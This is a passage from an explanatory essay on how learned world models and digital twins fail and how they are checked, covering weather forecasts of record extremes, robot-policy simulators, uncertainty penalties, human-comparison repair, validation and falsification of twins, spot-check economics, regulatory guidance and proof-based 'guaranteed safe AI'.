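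The test is harder than it looks, because a planet's own mass barely changes its path around a much heavier sun, so the training data contain little information about that mass. This can't explain all the errors, however, since three of the five formulas left out the distance to the sun, which was plain in the data.

Vafa and colleagues found a possible explanation in the board game Othello, where models often reconstructed a board that was wrong but had the same legal next moves as the real one. A model needs only the legal moves to predict the next move, so it can predict well while ignoring differences that matter for another task, such as working out which player has more pieces.

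### Weather beyond the record

Learned weather models show how far such predictions hold up outside the training data. They don't involve choosing actions, so no planner can exploit their errors.

*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compared three learned models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi, with HRES, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts' high-resolution physics-based forecast. The learned models were mostly more accurate over the whole of 2020, but HRES had smaller errors at almost every forecast length in about 249,000 cases where heat, cold or wind broke the local record for that month since 1979. The learned models underestimated these extremes, and by more when the record was broken by a larger margin. Zhang and colleagues took this as strong evidence that the models have a structural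 problem with extrapolation.

Part of this pattern would appear even if a model forecast the average perfectly. Suppose tomorrow's temperature is uncertain, with an average of 38°C and a standard deviation of 2°C, and the record is 40°C. The record has a 16 per cent chance of falling. GraphCast and similar models learn by minimising squared error, so their best forecast is the average, 38. On days when the record falls, the average temperature is about 41, so the forecast looks three degrees too low. A model that always forecast 41 would look excellent on those days but raise a false alarm on the other 84 per cent. Statisticians call this the forecaster's dilemma. To account for it, Zhang and colleagues also checked the days when the forecast itself exceeded the record, and HRES still did better.

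*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, October 2026) tested learned models that produce an ensemble, a set of possible forecasts used to estimate probabilities. The study counted the heat records in 2022 that were hotter than every forecast in the ensemble. The physics-based ensemble missed 39 to 45 per cent of records, depending on how far ahead the forecast was, while the learned model WeatherNext 2 missed 9 to 17 per cent. Records happened 48 per cent more often than the physics-based ensemble predicted, but almost exactly as often as WeatherNext 2 predicted. A standard statistical correction reduced the physics-based ensemble's misses to 9 to 16 per cent, but the corrected ensemble predicted records too often.

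Wessel and colleagues judged the forecasts against the European Centre's analyses of the weather. The learned models also start from those analyses, which might favour them, but the result held against measurements from weather stations.

Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, also studied 2022, using four learned ensembles and forecasts up to ten days ahead. For heat, the learned models' advantage grew as temperatures went further beyond the record. For wind, it shrank with more extreme records and longer forecasts. Using older single forecasts, they showed that changing only the dataset treated as the truth can reverse the ranking of models.

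*Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026), which Zhang co-wrote with Biegert and others, partly reconciles the results. HRES tends to score better when the score counts only extremes that happened, and learned models generally score better when it also counts false alarms. The learned models' errors are mostly misses, while those of HRES are mostly false alarms. Most of the difference comes from poor calibration (forecasts that are systematically too mild or too extreme) rather than an inability to tell dangerous days from ordinary ones. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) recalibrates every forecast in the same way, after which GraphCast and Fuxi are more informative than HRES in most settings.

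The right model depends on the decision. A health service that opens cooling centres when the chance of record heat passes 20 per cent needs reliable probabilities, and the evidence favours the learned ensembles. Someone who prepares only for the temperature in a single GraphCast forecast will be underprepared on the worst days. The evidence for learned models is weaker for forecasts of extreme wind a week ahead, and both ensemble studies cover only one year.

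### Judging video models by task success

Some world models generate video of what a camera would show after a given movement. Developers have often judged these models by how realistic the video looks. World-in-World, a benchmark that Jiahan Zhang and colleagues published in 2025, instead measures the share of tasks an agent completes when it uses the model to choose its actions. The agent proposes several actions, the model generates a video of each outcome, and the agent chooses one action and carries it out in a simulated environment. It then sees the result and repeats the cycle. The tasks include finding a place shown in a photograph and moving an object with a robot arm.

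Success depended more on controllability, or how closely the video followed the chosen action, than on how good the video looked. A good-looking video of a robot turning left is useless if the command was to turn right. Further training on recordings that pair actions with their results helped more than starting from a better video generator.

Agents in World-in-World also did better when they simulated more possible futures, whereas longer searches made plans worse in the experiments by Tian and colleagues. One likely reason is that the World-in-World agents mainly compared proposed actions and did not keep adjusting them to improve the outcomes the model predicted.

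### Ranking robot policies in a learned simulator

Testing a robot policy on real hardware is slow, so developers also run policies inside learned simulators. In 2025, Google's Gemini Robotics team reported testing eight versions of a policy in video generated by its Veo model. The team compared the results with more than 1,600 real trials on five tasks and found that the simulator predicted which versions would do better, including in unfamiliar scenes.

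A simulator can rank policies correctly and still get their success rates wrong. In another 2025 study, Julian Quevedo, Percy Liang and Sherry Yang found that their video model ranked the policies they tested correctly. But it underestimated the value of policies whose actions resembled the training data and overestimated the value of policies with unfamiliar actions. Overestimation is more dangerous, because a new policy that moves in unusual ways would get an inflated score.

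Suppose five policies really succeed in 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90 per cent of attempts, and the simulator predicts 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60 per cent. The correlation between the predicted and real rates is 1, but every prediction is 30 points too low. A developer could use the simulator to pick the best policy, but not to check whether that policy meets a requirement of 85 per cent. Estimating a success rate near 85 per cent to within 5 points, with 95 per cent confidence, takes about 196 real trials.

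Even a simulator whose predictions correlate highly with real results may be unable to separate two similar policies. If real success rates have a standard deviation of 15 points and the correlation is 0.9, predictions are still typically off by 6.5 points after correcting for any constant bias. If the corrected predictions put one policy 20 points ahead of another, the probability that it is really better is about 98 per cent. With a predicted lead of 5 points, that falls to 71 per cent. The simulator is therefore good for discarding weak candidates, but choosing between candidates with similar predicted scores requires real trials.

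### Penalising uncertain predictions

A common correction lowers the score of plans whose outcome the model is unsure about. Engineers usually measure this uncertainty by training several copies of the model on the same data, each from a different random starting point, and comparing their predictions. MOPO, a method that Tianhe Yu and colleagues published in 2020, has the agent maximise

$$\tilde{r}(s,a) = \hat{r}(s,a) - \lambda\,u(s,a)$$

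where $\hat{r}$ is the predicted reward for action $a$ in state $s$, $u$ is the uncertainty, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. If the penalty is always at least as large as the harm that the model's error could do, a policy's penalised score never exceeds what it really earns. A related method, MOReL, stops a rollout when the uncertainty passes a threshold.

The following invented example, with $\lambda = 1$, has a robot arm choosing among three plans.

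| Plan | Predicted reward | Disagreement between copies | Penalised reward | Real reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar grasp | 6 | 0.5 | 5.5 | 6 |
| Throwing the cube | 9 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Grasp that misses | 10 | 0.2 | 9.8 | 0 |

The penalty stops the arm from throwing the cube, but the arm still chooses the grasp that misses. All copies of the model learned from demonstrations without missed grasps, so they all wrongly predict that the cube will follow the arm, and the penalty can't correct an error they share.

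The method also multiplies the computation needed for training and simulation by the number of copies. It rules out some good plans, because the agent avoids whatever the data cover poorly. The arm would never have learned to throw, even if throwing really worked. The designer also has to choose $\lambda$. If it is too small, the agent can still exploit the model's errors, and if it is too large, the agent just repeats the recorded behaviour.

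### Letting the model judge plans instead of inventing them

Another correction keeps plans close to the training data. Tian and colleagues found that limiting individual actions to the range seen in training is not always enough. *CriticJEPA* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the whole sequence of actions close to the data. It trains a generator on recorded action sequences, each labelled with the state it reached. Given the current state and a goal, the generator proposes complete plans, and the world model only has to simulate them and choose one.

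In an experiment with a simulated four-legged robot in a maze, the planner H-JEPA adjusted its plans by following the world model's gradients for up to 90 steps. The real error of its plans, measured as distance from the goal, fell from 25.3 to 23.0 in the first ten steps and was 23.4 after 90. The predicted error fell throughout.

Liu and colleagues then took eight plans at a time from each of three sources, ran them from identical starting points and compared the results with the model's ranking of the plans.

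| Source of the plans | Rank correlation with real results | Model picked the best of eight | Average underestimate of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long gradient search | −0.03 | 12% | 17.4 |
| Recorded actions | 0.41 | 27% | 1.9 |
| Generator | 0.28 | 22% | 1.2 |

Picking at random would find the best plan 12.5 per cent of the time, so the model could not rank the plans that the search had optimised against it. The same model was useful for ranking unoptimised plans, but the optimised plans may also have been more alike, which would make them harder to rank.

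A further version of the method makes a few small changes to each proposal before the final choice. It minimises

$$C(a) + \frac{\lambda}{d}\,\lVert a - a_{\text{prop}} \rVert^2$$

where $C$ is the predicted cost of plan $a$, $a_{\text{prop}}$ is the original proposal and $d$ is the number of values in the plan. The second term penalises moving away from the proposal. Two steps worked best in one comparison, raising success from 84.0 to 94.7 per cent, while 20 steps gave 90.7.

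Across three independently trained world models, H-JEPA succeeded on 67.6 per cent of maze attempts. Choosing among generated plans succeeded on 78.7 per cent, and adding five small steps raised the rate to 89.1 per cent with about a twenty-sixth of H-JEPA's computation. Following a single proposal without the world model succeeded on only 44.7 per cent, so the world model helped considerably. On a task with a robot arm and a cube, however, the single proposal succeeded every time, so the world model could not improve the success rate.

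The saving in computation depends on recordings that connect many states to many goals, and on training a generator for each world model. On a hard version of a block-pushing task, the best variant succeeded in only 22.7 per cent of attempts. Even when choosing among eight generated plans, the model missed the best one more than three-quarters of the time. The model will also keep choosing a bad plan that looks familiar if it is confidently wrong about the result. All these tests took place in simulation.

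### Repairing a model with human comparisons

People can often see that a predicted event is impossible even if they couldn't control the robot themselves. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) uses this ability to correct the world model itself. A person sees two simulated outcomes and chooses the more physically realistic one. Asking which outcome is better for the task would favor errors such as a robot reaching its goal sooner by passing through a wall.

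The method assumes that the model's own probabilities should predict the person's choice:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\ell(A) - \ell(B))}}$$

Here $\ell$ is the logarithm of the probability the model assigns to an outcome. Suppose the model assigns a 60 per cent chance to the robot passing through the wall and a 30 per cent chance to it stopping. The formula predicts that the person will choose passing through two times in three. When the person chooses stopping instead, training raises the model's probability of stopping relative to passing through.

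A comparison carries much less information than a recording of what happened. Models that learned from scratch needed around a million comparisons to match the accuracy they got from 1,000 recorded steps. At five seconds each, a million comparisons would take one person about 35 working weeks. Bhamidipaty and colleagues therefore start with a trained model and ask for comparisons in situations where several copies of it disagree. With 1,600 comparisons, or just over two hours of work at the same speed, accuracy in a simulated maze of 10 by 10 squares rose from 87.6 to 97.2 per cent. When the situations were chosen at random, accuracy reached 93.2 per cent. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, the targeted comparisons improved the trained model, but randomly chosen ones made it worse.

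The labels came from a program that knew the correct outcome, so the experiments don't show how well the method works with people, who make mistakes and would miss subtle errors, such as a battery that drains slightly too slowly. The researchers measured the accuracy of the predictions and the disagreement between copies of the model, but not whether an agent that plans with the repaired model does better.

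Like the uncertainty penalty, RENEW can miss errors that every copy of the model shares. If every copy predicts that the cube will follow the arm after a missed grasp, RENEW is unlikely to request human input on that prediction. Retraining on the agent's own attempts can catch such an error, but it requires letting the robot fail, which may be too dangerous or expensive.

### World models inside language-model agents

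An agent built on a language model usually has no separate world model that engineers can test. When it decides which button to click on a website, its expectations about the result are implicit in the same network that chooses the action. Jonathan Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind proved in 2025 that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent must have learned a model of its environment. Their theorem applies to agents that can achieve a wide range of goals, including ones that take many steps, with a limited rate of failure compared with the best possible agent.

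The proof shows how to extract the model from the agent's choices. Suppose the agent is a robot pressing a sticky button that works 70 per cent of the time. An experimenter offers it two goals for its next 100 presses: the button works more than $k$ times, or it works at most $k$ times. A capable agent chooses the first goal when $k$ is small and switches to the second when $k$ is around 70. The switching point shows what probability of success the agent's behaviour implies. Repeating this for every state and action recovers the whole model, which is more accurate when the goals are longer and the agent fails less often.

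The theorem is compatible with the taxi experiment, in which the shortest-route model achieved one kind of goal but failed when it had to take a detour. Richens and colleagues also show that agents that pursue only immediate goals need not learn a world model. The proof assumes a finite, fully observable environment with fixed rules, unlike the internet or an office. It also doesn't establish that any current language-model agent is capable enough to meet its conditions, so an agent's success on familiar tasks doesn't prove that it has an accurate model.

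Direct measurements of language models are uneven, and some of the best known are old. In a 2024 study, Vafa and colleagues gave language models seating puzzles. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle but scored only 0.21 out of 1 on treating two sets of clues as equivalent when they allowed the same seatings. In the same year, Ruoyao Wang and colleagues asked GPT-4 to predict how the objects in text-based games change from one step to the next. Its best accuracy was about 60 per cent on steps where something changed. Because errors compound, it would seldom get more than a few such steps right in a row.

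GPT-4 is several generations old, so these scores are a poor guide to current models. Researchers have more recently trained language models specifically to simulate. In *From Word to World*, published in late 2025, Yixia Li and colleagues tested such models in five text-based environments. With enough training, the models kept track of the situation consistently over many steps. Agents also performed better when they used the model to check an action before taking it, which is especially useful for actions they can't undo, such as paying for an order.

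The gains depended heavily on how much of the agents' behaviour the training data covered and on how complex the environment was. A simulator trained mostly on successful purchases, with few examples of rejected cards or cancelled orders, would probably predict that a doubtful payment will go through.

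## Checks that keep decisions tied to the real system

Engineers were testing computer models long before anyone trained a world model. They routinely use verification, validation and uncertainty quantification (VVUQ), which the National Academies consider essential for digital twins.

### Testing a model that keeps changing

Verification means checking whether the program solves the model's equations correctly. Validation means determining how accurately the model represents the real world for its intended uses. Uncertainty quantification means calculating how far the model's results could be from the true quantities, taking every source of error into account.

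The electric van model would pass verification if the software correctly multiplied distance by 0.15. It would pass validation for town deliveries but fail for motorway trips, where the battery lasts half as far as predicted. Its narrow confidence interval would be poor uncertainty quantification, because it doesn't account for the air drag the model leaves out. Calling a model "validated" therefore means little without saying for what use.

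For an ordinary simulation, engineers can often do most of the verification, validation and uncertainty quantification (VVUQ) before anyone relies on the results. A digital twin keeps changing after that point. The National Academies list many possible changes: the real system ages, technicians replace sensors, data sources come and go, users ask for new kinds of decision, and the model itself updates. Any of these can undermine an earlier test, and the real system may enter states far from those the engineers first considered. The committee therefore concludes that VVUQ must be continual, and accepts that this will almost certainly slow progress.

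If a digital twin updates its model every week, and each update has a 0.5 per cent chance of introducing a serious fault, the chance of at least one such fault in a year is $1 - 0.995^{52}$, or about 23 per cent, even if the model passed its tests at the start of the year. Engineers can test each update before it takes effect, using a fixed set of past cases to check whether it broke something that used to work and a few fresh direct observations to check whether the real system has changed. Automating these tests would reduce the work, but the National Academies say that researchers still need to establish how far a twin can run them on itself during operation.

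### Claims that an intervention could refute

In *A digital twin should make a risky claim* (Nature Physics, 2026), De Domenico, d'Andrea and colleagues argue that the term "digital twin" is losing its scientific meaning. They would reserve it for a computational model that people can update, test against an intervention and show to fail. This is stricter than the National Academies' definition, which requires predictions but doesn't require them to be falsifiable.

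The paper warehouse's model of phone calls makes a risky claim of this kind by implying that a call adds 23 cartons to a customer's monthly order. In the manager's trial with 50 randomly chosen customers, the called and uncalled groups would differ by only about five cartons, give or take three, which would refute the model. A vaguer claim, such as "calls increase orders", would pass the same test, but it would not help her decide whether 50 more calls are worth the money. She has to decide in advance what result would count as failure, since it is easy to explain away a bad month afterwards.

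*Concordance Plausibility Check for Intervention-Conditioned Human Digital Twins* (2026) adds that credibility should be judged separately for each claim and use, rather than assigned to a twin as a whole. A twin of human physiology might support a claim about a treatment's average effect while its claim about one patient remains undecided. The paper proposes this method without testing it empirically, but the distinction fits the phone-call model, which forecast well and misjudged the effect of a call.

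### What records of past decisions can prove

Experiments are not always possible, and many organisations have only records of what they did before. *Causal Falsification of Digital Twins* (Cornish, Taufiq and colleagues, 2023) works out what such records can establish. It defines a digital twin as interventionally correct if, for every starting condition and every sequence of actions, the twin predicts the distribution of outcomes that those actions would really produce.

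No number of records can prove this without further assumptions, because each record contains only the outcome of the action somebody took. Doctors' unrecorded reasons for choosing a drug can confound the results, as office size did for the phone calls. Random assignment removes the problem. Assuming that the records contain everything that influenced the doctors' choices also removes it, but this assumption is seldom safe.

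Records can still prove a twin wrong. Suppose 100 patients arrive with similar symptoms, and doctors give 80 of them a drug. An hour later, the treated patients' heart rates average 90 beats a minute. Nobody knows how the drug would have affected the other 20, but suppose that every heart rate lies between 60 and 120. If $p$ is the share treated and $\bar{y}$ their average, the average $Q$ that would have resulted from treating everyone must satisfy

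$$p\,\bar{y} + (1-p)\,y_{\text{lo}} \;\leq\; Q \;\leq\; p\,\bar{y} + (1-p)\,y_{\text{up}}$$

where $y_{\text{lo}}$ and $y_{\text{up}}$ are the lowest and highest possible values. Here that means between 84 and 96. A twin that predicts an average of 100 is wrong, whatever the doctors' reasons were. A twin that predicts 94 survives, although it may also be wrong. If only 20 patients had received the drug, the limits would be 66 and 114, and few twins would fail.

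The economist Charles Manski published limits of this type in 1990. The limits become very wide for a series of treatments, because few patients receive any particular series. Cornish and colleagues extend them to patients whose condition develops in a particular way. Doctors often make more similar choices for these patients, which makes the limits narrower.

Researchers tested the Pulse Physiology Engine, an open-source simulator of the human body, against the records of 11,094 intensive care patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tests covered the first four hours of care, when doctors gave various doses of fluids and of drugs that raise blood pressure. The researchers ran 1,442 tests across 14 physiological quantities, and Pulse failed at least one test on ten of them, even after a correction for the number of tests. It failed 24 of 94 tests on blood chloride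 and 21 of 94 on sodium. Manski's original limits refuted Pulse in only one of 46 chloride tests. Pulse consistently underestimated chloride and skin temperature and overestimated sodium and glucose.

Simply comparing the twin's average with the recorded average would have been misleading. In one pair of blood bicarbonate cases, the limits refuted the prediction that was closer to the recorded average. The other prediction looked worse but could have been right, because too few patients had received that treatment to rule it out.

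Developers can use these results to decide what to repair, and doctors can use them to decide which outputs to distrust. The quantities that passed could still be wrong, and the results don't show how often the errors would change a treatment. The patients also came from one Boston hospital between 2001 and 2012, and the method assumes that future patients will respond in the same way.

### Judging decisions when outcomes vary by chance

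An organisation that acts on its digital twin's recommendation can compare the outcome with the prediction. But a good decision can turn out badly through bad luck, and each decision is made in different circumstances. *Tracking and Detecting Systematic Errors in Digital Twins* (Rhodes-Leader and Nelson, 2023), a Winter Simulation Conference paper, proposes a way to judge many different decisions together.

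After each decision, the organisation simulates the chosen action many times and finds the percentage of runs with a lower result than the real one. If the warehouse's order cost more in reality than in 930 of 1,000 simulated runs, its percentile is 93. Even with an accurate twin, 7 per cent of results will have a percentile of 93 or more, so one such result is unremarkable. Over many decisions, an accurate twin's percentiles should spread evenly between 0 and 100, whether the orders were large or small. If the twin is accurate, ten costs in a row will all be above the 50th percentile only about once in 1,000 times.

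Their main example is a simulated city with ten fire stations, each with five engines. When a major fire occupies several engines, the twin recommends moving two others so that as many new calls as possible get a response within 15 minutes. The researchers then changed the traffic signals in one area without telling the twin, which delayed some journeys by up to four minutes. In 92 of 100 simulated runs, the statistical tests detected the problem within 40 decisions.

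A city could take years to have forty major fires, and smaller errors take longer to find. In a separate experiment, the twin's average prediction was wrong by about a tenth of the usual variation in outcomes. The best test detected this in 12 per cent of runs after ten decisions, 37 per cent after 50 and 63 per cent after 100. Detection is considerably slower if the twin starts out accurate and then drifts. An alarm doesn't always mean the decisions are bad, because a twin that overestimates every option by the same amount will fail the test and still choose correctly.

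More seriously, the method tests only the option the twin chose. Suppose the twin correctly predicts that supplier A will cost $100 a delivery and wrongly predicts $120 for supplier B, who would really charge $80. The warehouse always uses A, every bill matches the forecast, and the test never detects the error. Cornish and colleagues' limits could reveal it if earlier managers had often used B. Otherwise the warehouse has to try B occasionally. Using B for one delivery in 20, at a predicted extra cost of $20, would add a predicted average of $1 per delivery.

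### When direct observation is worth its cost

Somebody still has to decide which decisions deserve a look at the real system. A check is worth making if

$$p \times L \times d > c$$

where $p$ is the chance that the decision rests on a material error (one large enough to make the decision wrong), $L$ is the resulting loss, $d$ is the chance that the check finds the error in time to prevent the loss, and $c$ is the cost of the check.

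Suppose the model's decision has a 0.2 per cent chance of being wrong ($p$) and a check has a 90 per cent chance of catching the error ($d$). If a wrong decision would lose $5 million, the check is worth up to $9,000. If the organisation can reverse the decision and lose only $20,000, the same check is worth up to $36. A $500 inspection is therefore worth paying for only in the first case, even though the model is equally reliable in both.

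False alarms reduce these values. If the check wrongly flags 1 per cent of sound decisions, and each false alarm costs $4,000 in delay, the average cost is about $40 per decision. That is small compared with $9,000, but it exceeds $36, so in the second case even a free check would do more harm than good.

The hardest number to estimate is $p$. An accountant can estimate the loss and the cost, and an engineer can estimate $d$ by planting known errors and counting how many the check finds. The model's stated uncertainty can't be used to estimate $p$, because it omits whatever the designers left out of the model. Incident records underestimate $p$ because they contain only the errors that somebody noticed. The rate can also jump when the system changes or the software starts searching a wider range of options.

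Random spot checks solve part of this problem. If staff check randomly chosen decisions against the real system, the share in which they find a material error estimates $p \times d$ directly, and the formula requires only that product. The choice has to be random because staff who check only decisions that look odd will never learn how many errors look normal.

Rare errors take many checks to measure. If 300 random checks find no errors, the true rate could still be as high as 1 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence, and a check on a $5 million decision could be worth up to $50,000. If 1,500 checks find three errors, the best estimate of the rate is 0.2 per cent and a check is worth $10,000, with a plausible range from about $2,000 to $29,000. Even the low end of that range justifies a $500 inspection. The estimate leaves out errors that the check cannot find, which is a reason to vary the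 method of checking from time to time.

Once an organisation knows its overall error rate, it can find more errors by checking the riskiest decisions first. *Digital Twins for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses a risk score computed from the twin's learned dynamics to choose which forecasts to compare with fresh observations. Suppose 20 of 10,000 decisions contain a material error, and half of those errors fall among the 100 decisions with the highest scores. Checking these 100 would find ten errors, while 100 random checks would find 0.2 on average. But a score that comes from the twin can miss the twin's blind spots, just as comparing copies of a world model failed to catch missed grasps, so a sensible plan keeps part of the budget for random checks.

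### Safeguards and the failures they catch

Organisations can also change the numbers in the formula. Keeping records up to date lowers the chance of an error, acting in small steps lowers the loss it causes, and installing an independent sensor raises the chance of finding it.

| Safeguard | Failures it can catch | Failures it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry dates on records | Entries that were true once | Entries that were wrong from the start |
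| Independent sensors | Faulty or misleading instruments, unrecorded losses | Wrong predictions from a correct state estimate |
| Trial run beside the old process | Software faults, bad inputs, poor forecasts | Effects of acting on the model's output |
| Staged action | Wrong predictions about interventions, exploited errors | Harm that appears slowly or only at full scale |
| Fallback that does not need the model | None by itself, but limits the damage from all of them | Errors that nobody has noticed |

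An entry's expiry date should depend on how fast the facts change. If 2 per cent of the sites in a database change their use each year, rechecking every entry annually keeps the share of wrong entries below 2 per cent. Rechecking every five years takes a fifth of the work but lets an entry's chance of being wrong rise to almost 10 per cent. Staff could recheck entries near homes and schools every year and the rest every five years. The software should also block the use of an expired entry until someone renews it, because people can ignore a reminder, as commanders allegedly did before the Minab strike.

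A second sensor adds little if it shares a fault with the first, as happened with the flow meters calibrated against the same bad reference. A different kind of measurement, such as weighing a pallet instead of scanning it again, is less likely to share the fault.

In a trial run, the organisation operates the new system alongside the old process for some months, acts only on the old one and investigates every disagreement. If the Post Office had treated disagreements between Horizon and branch records as possible signs of a fault in either, it would have had a reason to look for software errors. Like a silent deployment in a hospital, a trial run can't show how people will react once the organisation acts on the model.

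Acting in stages can limit the loss from a wrong decision. If a mistake would cost $5 million across a whole company, trying the decision at 1 per cent of its sites puts about $50,000 at risk. The stages should grow gradually because some effects depend on scale. For example, a short cut jams when too many drivers take it. An all-or-nothing decision, such as a missile strike, can't be staged, so checks beforehand matter more.

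A fallback might be a fixed reorder level, a local controller or a paper procedure. It has to work without the model's data as well as its recommendations, or one bad data feed will disable both the model and the fallback. Staff also need practice with it. If the Polish doctors really did lose skill after a few months with AI, a hospital can't assume its staff will perform as well as before when the software fails.

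### Guidance for builders and banks

Official guidance covers much of this, but little of it is binding. The University of Bath's *New Institute for Policy Research policy brief calls for stronger safeguards* (2026) summarises recommendations, published in November, on digital twins of buildings, infrastructure and heritage sites. One such twin helps the Isle of Wight's council and emergency services test how floods and landslips could cut off roads. The brief draws on an event where experts from universities, industry and government identified poor data, models that nobody checks against the real asset, and overreliance on automated outputs as sources of risk. They considered these systemic failures, not isolated technical faults.

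The brief recommends that government and standards bodies set minimum data requirements and clarify who is accountable when a digital twin is wrong. The strictest rules would apply where errors could cost lives, cut essential services or destroy irreplaceable heritage. Asset owners would keep clear responsibility for safety-critical decisions and regularly check their models against the real assets. These recommendations are expert opinion and don't show how often such twins fail.

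Banks have had more detailed guidance for longer. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, issued with two other US regulators on 17 April 2026, replaces a 2011 document. It divides validation into checking the model's design, comparing its outputs with real outcomes, and monitoring it as products, customers and markets change. Validation generally comes before first use. If a bank urgently needs an untested model, sound practice is to tell those affected about its limitations and consider restricting its use or monitoring it more closely.

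The guidance also recommends "effective challenge" by critics with enough expertise, independence and standing in the organisation to get a model changed. The helpline staff Lee Castleton rang about Horizon had no such standing. Banks should also consider risk across all their models, because several may rely on the same data or assumptions and fail together.

The Federal Reserve expects the guidance to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but they may act on unsafe practices or breaches of law that result from poor management of models. The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI as too new and fast-changing, leaving banks to work out their own controls. It also excludes software that applies fixed rules without a statistical, economic or financial theory behind it, so an accounting system like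 Horizon would probably not count as a model.

### Proofs about AI systems

Some researchers want a stronger check on AI agents than any sample of tests can provide. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and others propose combining a mathematical world model of how the AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification that defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves that, according to the world model, the system meets the specification. People or simple software could then check the proof without having to understand the AI.

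A proof that a robot avoids collisions can cover every journey that the world model allows, including ones nobody thought to test and ones that a planner would search for to exploit a gap. Testing alone would take about three million journeys without a collision to show, at 95 per cent confidence, that the robot collides less than once in a million journeys.

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set up a £59 million programme, Safeguarded AI, to develop the idea, with Dalrymple as its first director. The programme originally aimed to build an AI "gatekeeper" that would produce such proofs for other AI systems working in areas such as energy and transport. In late 2025 ARIA shifted the emphasis from training specialised AI for this purpose to developing mathematical tools for writing models, specifications and proofs, because general-purpose AI was rapidly improving at formal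 mathematics.

Critics object that the proof does not account for whatever the world model leaves out. Suppose a warehouse robot can see 2 metres ahead and its world model uses a braking deceleration of 2 metres per second squared, which is correct on a dry floor. Ignoring reaction time, the robot can stop within 2 metres from any speed up to $\sqrt{2 \times 2 \times 2}$, or 2.8 metres per second. A verifier can prove that a robot that keeps to this limit never hits a stationary obstacle. On a wet floor the robot brakes more slowly and can hit one, even though the proof is still valid. Andrew Dickson argued in a 2024 essay that this problem is general. Proofs concern symbols, he argued, and nobody has models or data detailed enough to give strong guarantees about most of the physical world, least of all about people.

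Small inaccuracies in the world model matter as well as omissions, because they compound as they do in a rollout. Suppose a proof limits the chance of failure in the model to 0.1 per cent over 100 steps. If the model's largest one-step error is 0.01 per cent, the limit for the real system rises to about 1.1 per cent, nearly all of it due to model error.

Supporters of the approach reply that an inexact world model is enough, as long as reality falls within the range of possibilities it allows. If the robot's model allows any deceleration down to 0.5 metres per second squared, the proof covers wet floors too. The speed limit falls by half, to 1.4 metres per second, but the guarantee depends on much weaker assumptions. The model also needs to cover only the system's particular task, and people can inspect its assumptions, whereas those behind an ordinary test are often unstated.

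They also propose monitoring the system in operation. If observations fall outside what the world model allows, the AI hands control to a simpler backup whose safety depends on fewer assumptions. The robot, for example, would stop if a wheel slipped more than the model allows.

These replies answer the objection best for slow-moving machines in physically simple settings. They are much weaker for an agent that persuades people or trades in markets, because nobody knows how wide a range of human reactions to allow for, and a range wide enough to be safe may rule out every useful action. Monitoring also works only if the omission has a detectable effect before it causes harm. A robot that skids on a wet patch in an empty aisle can slow down for the rest of the day, but if its first wet patch is 2 metres from a person, it will not stop in time.
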